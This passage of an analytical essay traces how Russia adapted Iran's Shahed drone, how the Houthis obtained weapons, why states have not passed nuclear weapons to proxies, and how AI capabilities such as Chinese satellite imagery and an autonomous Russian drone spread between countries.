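| Geran-5 | January 2026 | The shape of a cruise missile and a speed of up to 600 km/h |
| Geran-5K | Late October 2026 | A different body, harder for radar to detect |

The newest model, the Geran-5, looks unrelated to the Shahed. Sutton (2026), in *Russia's Geran-5 Low-Cost cruise missile/drone used for first time*, infers from its name that it comes from Alabuga. He adds that Russia has used far more Geran-4s and Geran-5s since about August 2026.

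CSIS attributes Russia's progress mainly to this fast loop between the front and the factory. Robert Tollast disagrees in *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap* (2026), a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank. He argues that the jet drones came from a years-long industrial strategy and depended on engineering skills that Russia could not have improvised. Ukrainian analysts predicted the jet drones in early 2025, but nobody heeded their warnings, and Ukraine focused mainly on cheap interceptor drones that have little chance of catching one.

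Both explanations seem partly right. Small changes improved the Geran-2 considerably, but CSIS itself reports that they eventually reached a limit, and that further improvement required new airframes and new production lines. Few other recipients could have done this. Iran and Pakistan also turned the Nodong into their own missiles, but Russia started with a far larger arms industry and could test every change in war. Autocracy does not seem to explain the speed of the changes, since Ukraine, a democracy in the same war, is also known for rapid improvisation.

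### How Iran lost its leverage

A supplier of finished weapons can threaten to stop deliveries, but Iran had sold Russia the blueprints, source code and training. Once Alabuga could build the drone and find parts elsewhere, Iran had little left to withhold. North Korea's missile customers also needed their supplier less after buying factories, but this took them decades, compared with two or three years for Russia.

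Iran had newer models to sell. In April 2023, when a delegation from Alabuga visited Iran to collect technology and source code, the Iranians demonstrated three other drones, including a jet-powered version of the Shahed. The Russians noted they could easily build these on the assembly lines they were already setting up. Iranian-made jet-powered drones appeared over Ukraine by January 2024. About a year later, Russia was setting up its own production with Chinese engines.

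Lamson and Notte (2025) judge in *The Pendulum Swings Back* that Russia's reliance on Iran peaked in late 2022 and 2023. Since then Russia has expanded its own production, found other sources of parts and moved to other designs, while North Korea has overtaken Iran as a supplier for the war. Meanwhile, Iran has come to need Russia more. Its war with Israel in June 2025, which the United States joined, exposed the weakness of its air defences and damaged its missile and drone industry.

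Russia gave Iran little help in that war. By mid-2025 it had delivered training aircraft, but there were no reliable reports that it had delivered the agreed Su-35 fighters. Lamson and Notte found no evidence that Russia helped Iran defend itself or retaliate. The two governments had signed a partnership treaty that January, but Russian officials pointed out that it did not oblige Russia to fight. President Vladimir Putin explained Iran's weak defences differently, saying that Russia had once offered a comprehensive air-defence system and Iran had declined it.

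Iran's loss of leverage is only part of the explanation. Lamson and Notte think Russia would never have fought Israel on Iran's behalf, however many drones it still needed. Iran had also said it would guarantee its own security and did not want to join a bloc. But Russia would have had a stronger reason to help protect Iranian factories if it had still depended on them.

Russia's drone programme is "critically dependent" on Chinese components, according to experts cited in Meduza's *Russia’s new jet drones are better at evading Ukrainian air defenses* (2026). China supplies engines, radios and antennas, so it has probably gained much of the leverage that Iran lost.

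### Improved drones for Iran

Western security officials and a person close to the Kremlin told the Financial Times that Iran asked Russia in 2026 for advanced Gerans to use in its war with Israel and the United States. According to Ynet's summary of the report, the request included jet-powered models. The Geran-5 can reportedly carry a 90-kilogram warhead about 1,000 kilometres, and some of its sensors use AI to recognise targets.

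The sources described a request, but it is unclear whether Russia agreed. Russia has reasons to refuse, because it wants the drones for its war in Ukraine and has been negotiating with the United States. Allegations that Russia sent Iran drone parts in 2026 are much less well documented than Iran's original sale to Russia.

If Russia did agree, Iran could probably make good use of the technology. C4ADS points out that the two countries' shared production methods make it easier for Russia to adopt Iranian improvements. Iran should likewise find it easier to adopt Russian ones, at least for drones that keep the old design. Bermudez and colleagues say that Iran is already gaining from Russia's war by seeing what gets past Ukraine's air defences. Similarly, knowledge from Iran's missile programme seemed to flow back to North Korea. A supplier that loses control of a weapon may therefore still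 benefit from what others do with it, though it has to ask them for the results.

### North Koreans on the production line

Alabuga has struggled to find enough workers. It recruited students, many under 18, for its drone factories, as the Institute for Science and International Security's *Alabuga SEZ Foreign Outreach and Student Exploitation Report* (2024) documents. A programme called Alabuga Start then brought in about 200 women, mainly from central and west Africa, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Propping up the home front* (2025).

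North Koreans have since joined the factory's workforce. In November 2026 a court in Yelabuga convicted one, Kang Chol Hun, of stealing a credit card and spending $133 with it. The case revealed that he worked at a key drone plant, according to *Petty theft case exposes North Korean worker at key Russian drone facility* (Sokolin, 2026). The MSMT, which monitors sanctions on North Korea, also reports that North Koreans are making military drones at Alabuga, and says it has high confidence in its findings. Russia lets many of them in on student visas, which disguises a breach of the UN's ban on employing North Koreans.

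The number of North Koreans in the Russian drone industry is much less certain. The Insider's *Russia employs thousands of North Koreans to build combat drones* (2026) reports an MSMT estimate of up to 25,000. Meduza's *Up to 25,000 North Koreans may be making military drones in Russia* (2026) gives the same figure more cautiously. But the MSMT also estimates that only 15,000 to 30,000 North Koreans in total were working in Russia at the end of 2025, and many of those work in construction. Unless far more arrived in 2026, 25,000 is probably too high.

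The same number appeared earlier in Militarnyi's *DPRK Plans to Send Thousands of Workers to Russia to Produce Drones*, which described a proposal to send 25,000 workers to Alabuga in exchange for training in how to operate drones. Ukrainian intelligence puts the number of workers assigned there lower, at up to 12,000, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea could bolster drone capabilities through workers at Russian factory* (2026). That figure also began as a plan, which Ukraine made public in November 2025.

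North Korea's government earns money from these workers whatever they learn. The MSMT estimates that each North Korean labourer in Russia earns about $7,500 a year and that the state takes 80 to 90 per cent of it. If 12,000 people work at Alabuga on those terms, the state's share would be $72 million to $81 million a year. Ukrainian intelligence says that recruiters promised about $2.50 an hour for shifts of at least 12 hours. The Insider's *Up to 12,000 North Koreans work under conditions of forced labor* (2026) reports that Victor Cha of CSIS and Joseph Kim of the George W. Bush Institute call this forced labour. The Moscow Times' *Rights Group Uncovers North Korean Forced Labor Network in Russia* (2026) reports that Global Rights Compliance, a group in The Hague, traced a network of Russian brokers who placed trafficked North Koreans in factories supplying the war.

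The workers could also take useful skills home, but labourers who fit the same part to every drone learn little about designing one. Engineers would learn much more. According to 38 North's *Alabuga* (2025), North Korea would probably send technicians and researchers along with the labourers. Bermudez and colleagues see a better-than-even chance that North Korean drone designers have at least visited the factory, but they say the nature of any North Korean role in design or production remains unknown.

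On 4 October 2026 a journalist asked Ukraine's president, Zelensky, whether Russia had given North Korea the technology behind its latest jet drones, and he answered, "Yes, of course." He added that Russia was sharing "all the technologies", but then said he only thought, and did not know, that this included ballistic missiles. He gave no evidence in these remarks, which were reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Russia shares jet-drone technology with North Korea, Zelensky claims*. Zelensky may have intelligence that he did not disclose, but he also has an interest in showing other countries that Russia's war endangers them. His claim is unproven but plausible, since Russia owes North Korea a good deal for its shells, missiles and soldiers.

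If it is true, a design that Iran sold to Russia has reached a third country in a much improved form. Iran is on good terms with North Korea and may not object, but it would have had little say because the jet models are largely Russia's own work.

### American and Chinese copies

Other countries have copied the design without help from Iran's government. The United States developed a drone based on the same design, called LUCAS, and first deployed it in Operation Epic Fury. China showed a similar drone, the Feilong-300D, at an air show in 2024. Neither country is a client of Iran, and the United States is a democracy, so copying the Shahed is not limited to autocracies or to states that received it in a transfer.

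The Shahed's Iranian engine is a clone of a German one, and when Russia wanted to stop relying on Iran for engines, it bought Chinese copies of the same German design. Western companies make some of the other parts. RBC-Ukraine reports that more than half of the foreign components in a Geran-3 came from the United States. These components presumably reached Russia without the American government's approval, much as European machine tools had reached Khan's workshops.

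The Shahed is fairly simple and others have since imitated it, so Russia might have built something similar even if Iran had refused to sell. Iran's help saved Russia time. Within a year of first receiving the drones, Russia was assembling its own, with Iranian instructors and a tested design, at a time when it was running short of missiles. The Chinese copy did not appear in public until about two years after Russia received its first shipment. A head start of a year or two could be worth $1.75 billion to a country at war.

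## Arming non-state groups, and what states hold back

Iran charged Russia a high price for its drones, but it has spent decades arming groups that pay it little or nothing. The best known is Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shi'ite movement that Iran's Revolutionary Guards helped found in the early 1980s. The most active today is the Houthi movement, which rules Yemen's capital and most of the country's north. A militia is harder to deter than a state, so a sponsor might be able to do harm through a proxy without being punished for it. If that works, a government might be tempted to hand over something much more dangerous than drones.

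### How the Houthis got their weapons

The Houthis began in the late 1990s as a revival movement among the Zaydis, who follow a branch of Shi'ite Islam, and fought six wars against Yemen's government. Reuters' *Explainer-How Yemen's Houthis went from a small mountain militia* (2026) describes how they gained ground when the state disintegrated in 2011 and built ties with Iran and Hezbollah. In 2014 they seized the capital, Sanaa, prompting a Saudi-led coalition to intervene against them.

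Some of the Houthis' arsenal came from within Yemen. Al-Qadhi (2026), in *How the Houthis' Enemies Made Them a Regional Power*, notes that they captured the Yemeni army's weapons, and cites reports that Ali Abdullah Saleh, the president they were fighting, had once armed them to weaken one of his own generals. He thinks Iranian help was significant, but that their enemies' divisions and repeated miscalculations also explain their rise. The army's stock included Scud missiles, perhaps including the 15 that the *So San* brought from North Korea in 2002. If so, North Korea indirectly helped arm the Houthis by selling missiles to a government that later fell.

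Iran denies arming the Houthis. It told UN investigators that the Burkan, a longer-range missile the Houthis fired at Saudi Arabia, was a Yemeni upgrade of those old Scuds, according to The Jordan Times. But in 2018 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, reported that some components from five of the missiles came from Iran. New weapons followed in 2019, including a delta-winged drone and a cruise missile. Levant News' *Yemen’s Houthi militia in possession of new arms* reports that UN experts found these weapons resembled Iranian models but did not say whether Iran's government had delivered them.

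A later UN report, quoted by TRENDS MENA, found that the Houthis were by then assembling most types of their drones, explosive boats and short-range rockets in their own territory. They bought engines and electronics abroad through intermediaries in Europe, the Middle East and Asia. By 2024 and 2025, production materials made up more than 80 per cent of the goods seized on their way to the Houthis, according to a Century Foundation database described in EconoTimes' *Arms Seizure Data Point to Houthi Shift Toward Local Weapons Assembly* (2026).

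Many of these goods are ordinary commercial products. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025) lists drone engines and flight controllers in a consignment of "fabrics" from China, and ship-tracking receivers in a container of school supplies. In July 2025 the Panel inspected containers from Shanghai whose papers listed aluminium for construction. The containers held a little aluminium at the back, but most of the rest was undeclared cargo, including carbon fibre for drone wings. Nobody had tried to hide the undeclared goods, because the ship had been heading for a Houthi port until air strikes damaged the port and forced the ship to divert.

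The Houthis still import finished weapons, however. In June 2025 Yemeni government forces stopped a dhow, a traditional sailing vessel, carrying more than 750 tons of arms and equipment. The cargo included advanced cruise, anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles with Iranian characteristics, and manuals in Farsi. The Houthis seem to assemble the simpler weapons themselves and import some of the most advanced ones. Russia took over production of the Shahed much more completely, but it had a contract and a large industry, and it faced no blockade.

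The trainers matter as much as the parts. A senior Iranian general has reportedly left Sanaa, but confidential sources told the UN Panel that Hezbollah's missile and drone specialists remain and advise the Houthis. Hezbollah learned these skills from Iran, which sent it rockets for decades, mostly through Syria. Before its war with Israel in 2023 and 2024, outside estimates of its stockpile ranged from about 120,000 to 200,000 rockets and missiles. The fall of Syria's government in December 2024 made Hezbollah much harder to supply, but its members can still teach others what they know.

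The Panel had no arms expert when it wrote its 2025 report and could not enter Houthi territory, so it relied heavily on confidential sources and on the Yemeni government, which is fighting the Houthis. But others have reached similar conclusions. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Houthis expand Red Sea threat with Iranian weapons, foreign tech*, Conflict Armament Research, which also traced the North Korean missiles in Ukraine, finds that both Iranian support and foreign-made components sustain the Houthis' weapons programmes. وكالة خبر للأنباء's *تقرير فريق الخبراء الأممي* (2026) says UN experts have since seen local manufacture expand further.

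### What the weapons did

Saudi Arabia was the Houthis' first foreign target. In December 2021 the Saudi-led coalition said that the Houthis had fired 430 ballistic missiles and 851 armed drones at the kingdom since 2015, killing 59 civilians. The coalition was a party to the war, so its figures are not neutral. A ceasefire in 2022 largely stopped the attacks. The Houthis resumed them on 13 July 2026, during the war of the United States and Israel against Iran, and declared a blockade of Saudi ports a week later.

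The Houthis began their campaign against shipping in November 2023, when they seized a cargo ship, the *Galaxy Leader*, in what they called solidarity with Palestinians in Gaza. Armed Conflict Location and Event Data, which tracks political violence, counts attacks on 178 vessels over two years, with four ships sunk and nine sailors killed. Two of those ships, the *Magic Seas* and the *Eternity C*, sank in July 2025. The Houthis often surround a ship with small boats, hit it with drones and then fire anti-ship missiles.

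Avoiding the attacks cost far more than the direct damage they did. According to the UN Panel, traffic through the Suez Canal, which normally carries about 15 per cent of world trade, fell by 70 per cent. Ships went round southern Africa instead, which added about two weeks to each voyage. The average cost of moving a container rose from $1,660 in 2023 to nearly $6,000 in 2024. Egypt lost more than 70 per cent of the roughly $10 billion a year it had been earning from the canal. These figures come from governments and shipping companies, and other causes may explain part of the rise in prices. Even so, a group that could not have built an anti-ship missile on its own had disrupted one of the world's main trade routes. In May 2026, seven months after the Houthis paused these attacks, about 31 ships a day passed through the Bab el-Mandeb strait at the Red Sea's southern end, compared with 75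 before the campaign.

The weapons were much less effective against a well-defended country. Israel told the Panel that the Houthis fired 101 ballistic missiles at it between September 2024 and early July 2025. Israeli defences intercepted 57, another 38 failed, and four hit.

The United States carried out more than 800 strikes on the Houthis over about two months in the spring of 2025 but did not disarm them. Although American estimates showed a major drop in missile launches, military experts from several countries told the Panel that the strikes had a limited effect on Houthi capabilities. The strikes destroyed stores and killed some of the people who built and flew the weapons, but enough people still knew how to make more. XCEPT, a research programme on cross-border conflict, attributes the group's resilience to its scattered suppliers and says the Houthis can now fire at targets up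 to 2,600 kilometres away.

In September 2026 the Houthis took control of the Bab el-Mandeb. Two months later the UN Security Council unanimously renewed its sanctions and moved to cut off the dual-use components and chemicals that the group uses in its weapons (Kossaify, 2026, *UN Security Council unanimously agrees moves to halt Houthi drone and missile*).

### How far Iran controls the Houthis

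In 2014 the Houthis reportedly ignored Iran's advice not to seize Sanaa. In April 2015 a spokesperson for the US National Security Council said that Iran did not exert command and control over them, even though the United States had a strong incentive to blame Iran. In 2018 an Iranian news agency quoted a Revolutionary Guards commander as saying that the Houthis had struck two Saudi oil tankers because the Guards told them to. The Guards called the quotation a "Western lie".

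Later evidence is also mixed. UN experts reported in 2024 that support from Iran, Hezbollah and Iraqi armed groups had turned the Houthis from a local group into a powerful military organisation, according to ABC News' *Iran's help has transformed Yemen's Houthi rebels into a potent military force*. But when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the Houthis waited a month before firing at Israel. Iran may have told them to hold back, or they may have been deciding for themselves whether the war was worth joining.

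The Houthis also raise their own money by taxing businesses, imports and fuel. The UN Panel puts revenue from telecommunications alone at about $92 million. Iran could hurt the Houthis by withholding advanced missiles and advice, but probably could not shut them down. It seems better able to encourage them to do what they already want than to stop them.

The clearest sign of the Houthis' independence is that they arm and train other groups. The Panel reports that they have sold weapons to Al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Somalia, and trained its members to make bombs and use drones. One Somali go-between confessed to helping nearly 400 people travel to Yemen for training, and named two Houthi engineers who had gone to Somalia to teach. Al-Shabaab can now use drones for surveillance and is trying to learn how to attack with them. The Panel also reports that the Houthis have trained members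 of al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen.

Much of this comes from Somali and Yemeni officials and from confidential sources, but the Panel reports that the go-between had evidence on him that supported his confession. Both recipients are Sunni militants with no loyalty to Shi'ite Iran. The Panel attributes the dealings with Al-Shabaab to the Houthis' own wish for money and regional influence. If the Panel is right, these onward transfers gave Iranian know-how to groups that Iran might not have chosen to arm.

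### Why no state has given away a nuclear weapon

No state is known to have given a nuclear weapon to a non-state group. The United States and the Soviet Union armed guerrillas on several continents during the Cold War but did not give them nuclear weapons. States seem to have shown similar restraint with chemical weapons. Syria had a large stock of them and was a close ally of Hezbollah, but it is not known to have given the group any.

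The political scientists Lieber and Press (2013), in *The Sham of All Fears*, explain the nuclear restraint by the fear of getting caught. A state that could arrange an anonymous nuclear attack could destroy an enemy and escape punishment, and they accept that the worry is logical. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, they argue that the attack would not stay anonymous. The argument has four premises:

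1. A state that gave terrorists a nuclear weapon would face ruinous retaliation if the victim found out.
2. Investigators would very probably identify the group that used it.
3. Once they knew the group, they could easily identify the sponsor.
4. The victim would retaliate without waiting for proof that would satisfy a court.

The Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* supports its second premise with data from a decade of terrorist attacks. According to the paper, investigators traced 73 per cent of high-casualty attacks to the perpetrators, and 97 per cent of attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally.

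The third premise depends on how few states sponsor terrorism and how few terrorist groups have more than one sponsor. In 2013 Lieber and Press counted only one sponsor, Pakistan, that had nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism* repeats their example for the fourth premise: if Hezbollah attacked Israel with a nuclear weapon and Israel suspected Iran of supplying it, it is hard to imagine Israel's leaders holding back because of lingering doubts.

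Whether an attack is worthwhile for the sponsor depends heavily on the chance that the victim will trace the weapon. Suppose that the victim would respond to a successful trace by destroying the regime. If the chance of tracing is 73 per cent, the leader would have to value the attack nearly three-quarters as much as staying in power, compared with only a twentieth as much if the chance is 5 per cent. No leader calculates this precisely, and 73 per cent is the rate for identifying the group, which is only the first step towards identifying the sponsor. But a nuclear attack would prompt a far larger investigation than any in the data.

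One conventional attack comes close to testing whether a sponsor can hide behind a proxy. On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit two Saudi oil sites, Abqaiq and Khurais, and briefly halved the country's oil output. The Houthis claimed responsibility. The United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, and UN experts concluded that the weapons could not have flown that far from Houthi territory. Iran denied involvement, and neither the United States nor Saudi Arabia bombed it in response. The case supports the premises about tracing, but it also shows that a victim may trace an attack and still not retaliate heavily, at least when the attack causes no known deaths.

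If the short list of terrorism sponsors includes only one that could have given away a nuclear weapon, the absence of any such transfer is weak evidence about what these states would do. The Cold War record is broader, but the superpowers had other reasons to refuse, including the fear that a guerrilla group would start a war between them.

### Scientists, collapsing states and false confidence

Lieber and Press's argument covers only governments that decide to hand over a weapon. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied in *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) that nuclear terrorism is still a threat even if such a decision is unlikely. An individual who leaks technology, for example, does not have to weigh the destruction of the country as its leader does. A. Q. Khan sold technology to governments, but two other Pakistani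 nuclear scientists met Osama bin Laden.

Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudhry Abdul Majeed had both retired from the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, where Mahmood had been a director-general. In 2000 Mahmood founded Ummah Tameer-e-Nau, officially a charity working in Afghanistan. Katie Mantell reported for the science news site SciDev.Net that both men admitted meeting bin Laden at least twice in 2001. Pakistan detained them on 23 October that year, after an American request (Albright and Higgins, 2002, *Pakistani Nuclear Scientists*).

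Accounts conflict about what they told him. Mahmood said years later that he had wanted money for a technical college in Kabul, Dawn reported. In Lawrence Journal-World's *Bin Laden sought Pakistani's help to make nuclear weapons*, his son says that bin Laden asked how to make a nuclear bomb and whether Mahmood would help, and that Mahmood refused and warned that building one was "not child's play". The United Nations sanctions listing *Majeed Abdul Chaudhry* states that the charity gave bin Laden and the Taliban information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The Mapping Militants Project's *Ummah Tamir-e-Nau* calls the charity a front for helping them. At the time of Mantell's report, Pakistan had charged neither man and saw no sign that they had handed over information or materials.

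The family had an obvious reason to play down the meetings, and Pakistan's government wanted to avoid blame. The UN listing dates from December 2001, when governments were acting quickly on limited intelligence. The scientists probably talked about weapons in general terms, and there is no good evidence that they gave bin Laden anything he could have built.

The objection about individuals is therefore half right. Fear of retaliation against Pakistan did not stop two retired Pakistani nuclear experts from meeting Osama bin Laden, and Pakistan detained them only after the attacks of 11 September. But the two men could offer only their knowledge. Al-Qaeda would still have needed weapons-grade material, equipment and a team with the tacit knowledge to use them. The lack of these, rather than the threat of retaliation, stopped it from getting a bomb this way.

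Another objection is that threats do not deter a collapsing government. If a nuclear-armed state broke up, its weapons could reach a group without any official deciding to supply them, and the victim might have nobody to punish. The Houthis acquired the Yemeni army's missiles in much this way. The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 is one partly reassuring precedent, because no nuclear warhead is known to have reached a non-state group afterwards.

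Leaders may also overestimate their ability to keep a secret, and some have done so. This weakens deterrence, which depends on whether they expect to be traced. North Korea helped Syria with a hidden reactor for about a decade, but Israel found and bombed it. Lieber and Press recognise this problem and recommend that officials advertise how well they can trace an attack instead of emphasising the danger of nuclear terrorism. That might persuade a cautious government, but probably not one that believes it has found a new way to hide its role.

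### If attacks were hard to trace

States share weapons when they could withstand being identified as the supplier, and hold back those that could ruin them if traced back. Iran did not need real secrecy to arm the Houthis. Investigators kept finding Iranian designs in the wreckage, but for years the main consequences for Iran were sanctions and lost cargo. Iran could tolerate those, but no regime could expect to survive the discovery that it had supplied a bomb that destroyed a city.

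States might give non-state groups AI systems that help with hacking or making biological weapons, or they might withhold them. Much depends on whether the victim could trace the help. Investigators linked drones and missiles to Iran partly from debris, but a copied computer file leaves none. If many governments and companies had similar models, or if a developer had published the weights, there could also be so many possible suppliers that knowing which group carried out an attack would reveal little about who had equipped it.

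States would probably be willing to share hacking tools with non-state groups. Victims often trace cyberattacks to a government eventually, but they usually respond with sanctions or criminal charges. A sponsor would worry more about an attack that killed many people, for instance by shutting down hospitals or power supplies, because the victim might treat it as an act of war.

An engineered pathogen could do damage closer to that of a nuclear weapon, but a victim would find it harder to trace. An outbreak can look natural at first, and governments still disagree about where Covid-19 came from. On Lieber and Press's reasoning, a low chance of discovery would remove most of the deterrent. But a sponsor would have another reason to refuse, because a contagious disease could reach its own population even if the transfer stayed secret. This restraint would be weaker if the agent were not contagious,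 or if the government believed it could protect its own people.

Neither kind of restraint would stop an individual who did not care about the consequences. An engineer with access to an AI model's weights might be able to copy them, whereas Mahmood could not have taken a uranium-enrichment plant to Afghanistan. For biological capabilities, such leaks may be more dangerous than gifts from governments.

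## What passing on AI involves

A government can pass on artificial intelligence without handing over a model. It can sell analysis produced on its own computers, or ship a weapon with trained software inside. To give an ally more, it can send the weights of a model, or the chips and engineers needed to train and run one. The supplier keeps the most control when it sells analysis as a service and the least when it sends the weights.

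### Satellite images for Iran

The Chinese company MizarVision posted satellite images of American forces on social media before and during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. Its software uses AI to find and label aircraft, ships and missile-defence systems in the images, and combines the images with the position signals that planes and ships broadcast. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*, the posts gave the number and types of aircraft gathering at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and showed the movement of two aircraft carriers to the region.

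It is unclear where MizarVision gets its images. Some seem to come from American and European satellites, but the American operators Vantor and Planet Labs say they do not supply the company. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, understands that MizarVision buys many of its images from Jilin-1, a Chinese constellation of more than 150 satellites.

The company may also be exaggerating what it can do. A person in China's defence industry who knows its platform told reporters that it has no real-time access to American images. Jing'an Technology, another firm in the same city, posted and then deleted what it called a recording of communications between two American stealth bombers. American officials doubted that Chinese firms could intercept such communications and disagreed about whether the firms' tools were a real threat.

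There is better evidence for the transfer of a satellite. The Irish Times' *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases* (2026), a Financial Times investigation based on leaked Iranian military documents, reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards agreed in September 2024 to pay about $36.6 million for control of the TEE-01B satellite. A Chinese company, Earth Eye, built the satellite, launched it from China and transferred it to its customer once it was in orbit. Army Recognition's *Iran Purchased Chinese TEE-01B High-Resolution Satellite to Target US Bases* points out that this made the sale hard to see, because no sensitive hardware had to cross a border.

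The TEE-01B can pick out details about half a metre across. The Guards' best previous military satellite had a resolution of about five metres, too coarse to identify an aircraft. According to the leaked logs, the new satellite photographed Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia on 13, 14 and 15 March. On 14 March President Donald Trump confirmed that an attack had hit American planes there.

Iran controls the satellite through ground stations that belong to Emposat, a company in Beijing. This protects Iran, because its enemies have bombed its own ground stations but could hardly bomb a Chinese one in another country. It also gives China a way to take the capability back. If Emposat stopped relaying commands and images, Iran might not be able to use the satellite it owns. Emposat has denied knowing that Iran used the satellite through its stations, according to an article cited by Ifri (2026),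 a French research institute.

On 8 May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies. In the US State Department's *Disrupting Iran’s Overseas Military Procurement Networks* (2026), the accusations against them differ:

| Company | Accusation |
|---|---|
| MizarVision | Publishing images that showed American military activity during the war |
| Earth Eye | Providing satellite images to Iran |
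| Chang Guang, which runs Jilin-1 | Collecting images of American and allied bases to meet Iranian requests, and earlier giving the Houthis images for targeting American forces |

MizarVision made the most obvious use of AI. The State Department sanctioned the company under a rule against giving Iran assistance related to arms, but the only act the department described was publishing the images. The accusations against the other two companies concern images supplied to Iran or collected for it, and do not mention AI. The case is therefore good evidence that Chinese companies sell military intelligence as a service, but weaker evidence that AI made much difference to that service.

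China's foreign ministry called the sanctions unilateral and illegal, according to The Vibes' *China denounces US sanctions on firms accused of assisting Iran’s military operations* (2026). The sanctions seem to have had little effect. China in Space's *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties* reports that Chang Guang and MizarVision kept making public statements as though nothing had happened.

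On 17 July Iranian ballistic missiles struck housing at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan, killing three American soldiers and wounding four. American officials told The Wall Street Journal that Iran had obtained high-resolution images of the base from Chinese sources before and after the attack. Ynet's *Iran obtained Chinese satellite images before deadly strike on US troops* (2026) reports that the officials called this the clearest evidence so far that Chinese support had led to American deaths. They did not name the suppliers, and i24NEWS's *US links Chinese satellite imagery to Iranian strike that killed 3 troops* (2026) notes that they did not accuse the Chinese government of direct involvement.

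China rejected the allegation and demanded proof. *US attempts to blame China for Jordan base attack* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes an embassy spokesman who said that China's cooperation with Iran complied with international law. Chinese military analyst Song Zhongping argued that anyone can buy such images, including from American and European companies.

Song's argument is weaker in wartime. By then an American satellite operator was withholding its images of the war zone at its government's request, while Chinese companies faced no such limit, according to To Vima. But the Chinese images were probably only one of Iran's sources. Iran also had its own satellites, informants and images from Russia, and the target was a housing block in a fixed location. The officials' account makes it likely that Chinese images helped Iran plan the strike or check the result,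 but it doesn't show that the strike would have failed without them.

Images matter more for targets that move. Hindustan Times' *Chinese satellite intel helped Iran target US bases, track Hormuz ships* (2026) describes a report that Chinese data also improved Iran's ability to track ships in the Strait of Hormuz. A ship's position is out of date within hours, so Iran would lose this ability almost as soon as the data stopped.

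For that reason, a service is the easiest form of AI to take back. If a single company refused to provide the service, that might not achieve much, since China has more than 640 commercial Earth-observation satellites and a reseller in Dubai advertises images with "no export license delays". The Chinese government could do more. A former Western intelligence official told the Financial Times that no Chinese company could launch a satellite without official approval. If so, the government could probably stop most of this trade and has chosen not to. Fedasiuk points out that private companies let a state benefit from their work while disclaiming responsibility for it, much as Pakistan did with A. Q. Khan.

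Services can also fall outside promises not to supply weapons. Trump said in July that China's leader, Xi Jinping, had told him that neither China nor its companies would give or sell weapons to Iran, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Enabling Iran* (2026). That promise arguably does not cover satellite images.

### Targeting without an operator

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026) reported for The New York Times, in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, that nobody was steering it. According to Ukrainian officials and drone experts, its operators had programmed it to fly to the station, and onboard software then picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

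The evidence comes mostly from wreckage, and Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarizes it. The drones in these attacks had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. Investigators found Jetson Orin minicomputers, made by the American company Nvidia, in the wreckage. The data on the minicomputer from the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so investigators could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course and code showing which objects it had been trained to attack.

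Most of this depends on statements by Ukrainian officials. Reporters saw the remains of two similar drones but apparently not of the one that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed that the parts in the reporters' photographs were Jetson Orins. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the module the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. A minicomputer could also serve simpler purposes, such as navigation, so the missing antennas and the code are important evidence too.

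Bondar said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians, though it may not be the first attack of this kind. The OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, summarises a September 2025 article about another Russian drone, the V2U. According to that summary, the V2U could find and attack targets without any communication link and had already attacked groups of people, including at markets.

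Autonomy was also limited. People chose the city and the petrol station, and the software chose only what to hit there. In earlier drones, AI steered the last stretch of the flight after a pilot had picked the target. Ukraine has also tested drones in occupied Crimea that select their own targets, though nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

If Russia gave an ally such a drone, the ally would get an airframe, a cheap computer and a trained model together. Its crews would need little training and no skilled pilots to fire the drones it received, and an enemy would have no radio link to jam. But software trained to find propane tanks in Ukraine would not find a warship in the Gulf. A recipient with different enemies would need new maps, new training data and people who could retrain the model.

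Russia has a great deal of such data. Its defence ministry has opened a database of combat video to more than 40 organisations that train AI for drones, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset*. An ally given access to that database and to the people who use it would gain far more than one given a crate of drones. The ally would also not need the most advanced AI. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) argues that Russia lags well behind in general-purpose models but has become a leader in narrow military uses.

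Russia could not take the drones back, and a drone without an antenna cannot receive an order to stop, so its only leverage would be over future deliveries and updates. The hardware offers little leverage because Nvidia's Jetson Orin costs a few hundred dollars. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) notes that Nvidia does not sell them in Russia, but resellers do.

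None of these accounts describes Russia passing the Molniya's software to another country. The closest case is Iran's reported request for advanced Gerans, some of which have sensors that use AI to recognise targets. It is unclear whether Russia agreed.

Other countries have already exported weapons that choose their own targets. In the 1990s, Israel sold China the Harpy, a drone that searches for radar signals and dives at their source. It uses no machine learning, but nobody approves the individual target. When China sent some Harpys back to Israel for work in the 2000s, the United States pressed Israel to keep them, but Israel eventually returned them to China without upgrading them.

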